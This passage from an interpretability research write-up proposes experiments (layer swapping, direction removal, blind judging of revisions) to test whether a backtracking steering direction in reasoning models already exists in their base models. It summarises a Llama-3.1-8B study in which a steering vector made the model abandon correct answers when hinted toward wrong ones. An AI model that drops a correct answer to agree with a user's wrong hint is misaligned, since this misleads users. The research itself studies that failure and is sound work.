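| Move vectors for unrelated behaviors between the same two models | Reuse specific to backtracking from the general survival of directions. Backtracking should stand out in its cosine or its effect. |
| Compute the vector from the base model's own changes of approach | A signal about the argument from a cue in the reasoning model's writing. The vector should still make the reasoning model revise. |
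| Test every layer and many strengths in the base model, then train a vector for revision | Timing from repurposing. If an extracted vector makes the base model revise, timing gains support. If even a trained one fails, repurposing or a new direction is more likely. |
| Remove the base-derived direction from the reasoning model | Repurposing from a new direction. Natural backtracking should fall if the model depends on the old signal. |
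| Combine the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of the other | Repurposing from timing, by testing separately who writes the signal and who responds to it. |
| Have judges mark real revisions without knowing which model was steered | Timing from format. Revisions should increase at flawed steps, along with accuracy, and not just the use of "Wait". |
| Repeat everything with RL and distillation from one base model | Effects of the training method from effects of the base model. |

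Combining the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of the other would test the two senses of "having" a direction most directly. If a model with base lower layers and reasoning upper layers backtracks at flawed steps, the base model already produces a usable signal, as the repurposing hypothesis predicts. If a model with reasoning lower layers and base upper layers does so, the base model already responds to the signal, which favors the timing hypothesis. If neither backtracks, training may have created both parts, or the two halves may not work together. Checking whether the combined models can still do ordinary arithmetic would help distinguish these two explanations.

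*Many Biases, One Circuit* shows that such experiments are feasible with Llama-3.1-8B. It studies how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The researchers took the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at layer 12 and added it to the base model's activations. The steered base model then gave in to the hint in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random vector had no such effect. Base Llama can therefore respond to a direction from its fine-tuned version, which makes its failure to backtrack more informative. Steering also made the base model less accurate without hints. It answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

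The same researchers set rules for success before exchanging attention patterns between two checkpoints of a model. Their main exchange, in six middle layers, initially failed one of these rules because some random sets of layers worked almost as well. Those sets turned out to include a layer with an important attention head. In a second round with new rules, none of 20 random sets without that layer had a substantial effect. A backtracking study would also need to set its rules in advance, because with 32 layers, several token windows and many strengths to choose from, some combination will probably appear to support almost any hypothesis.
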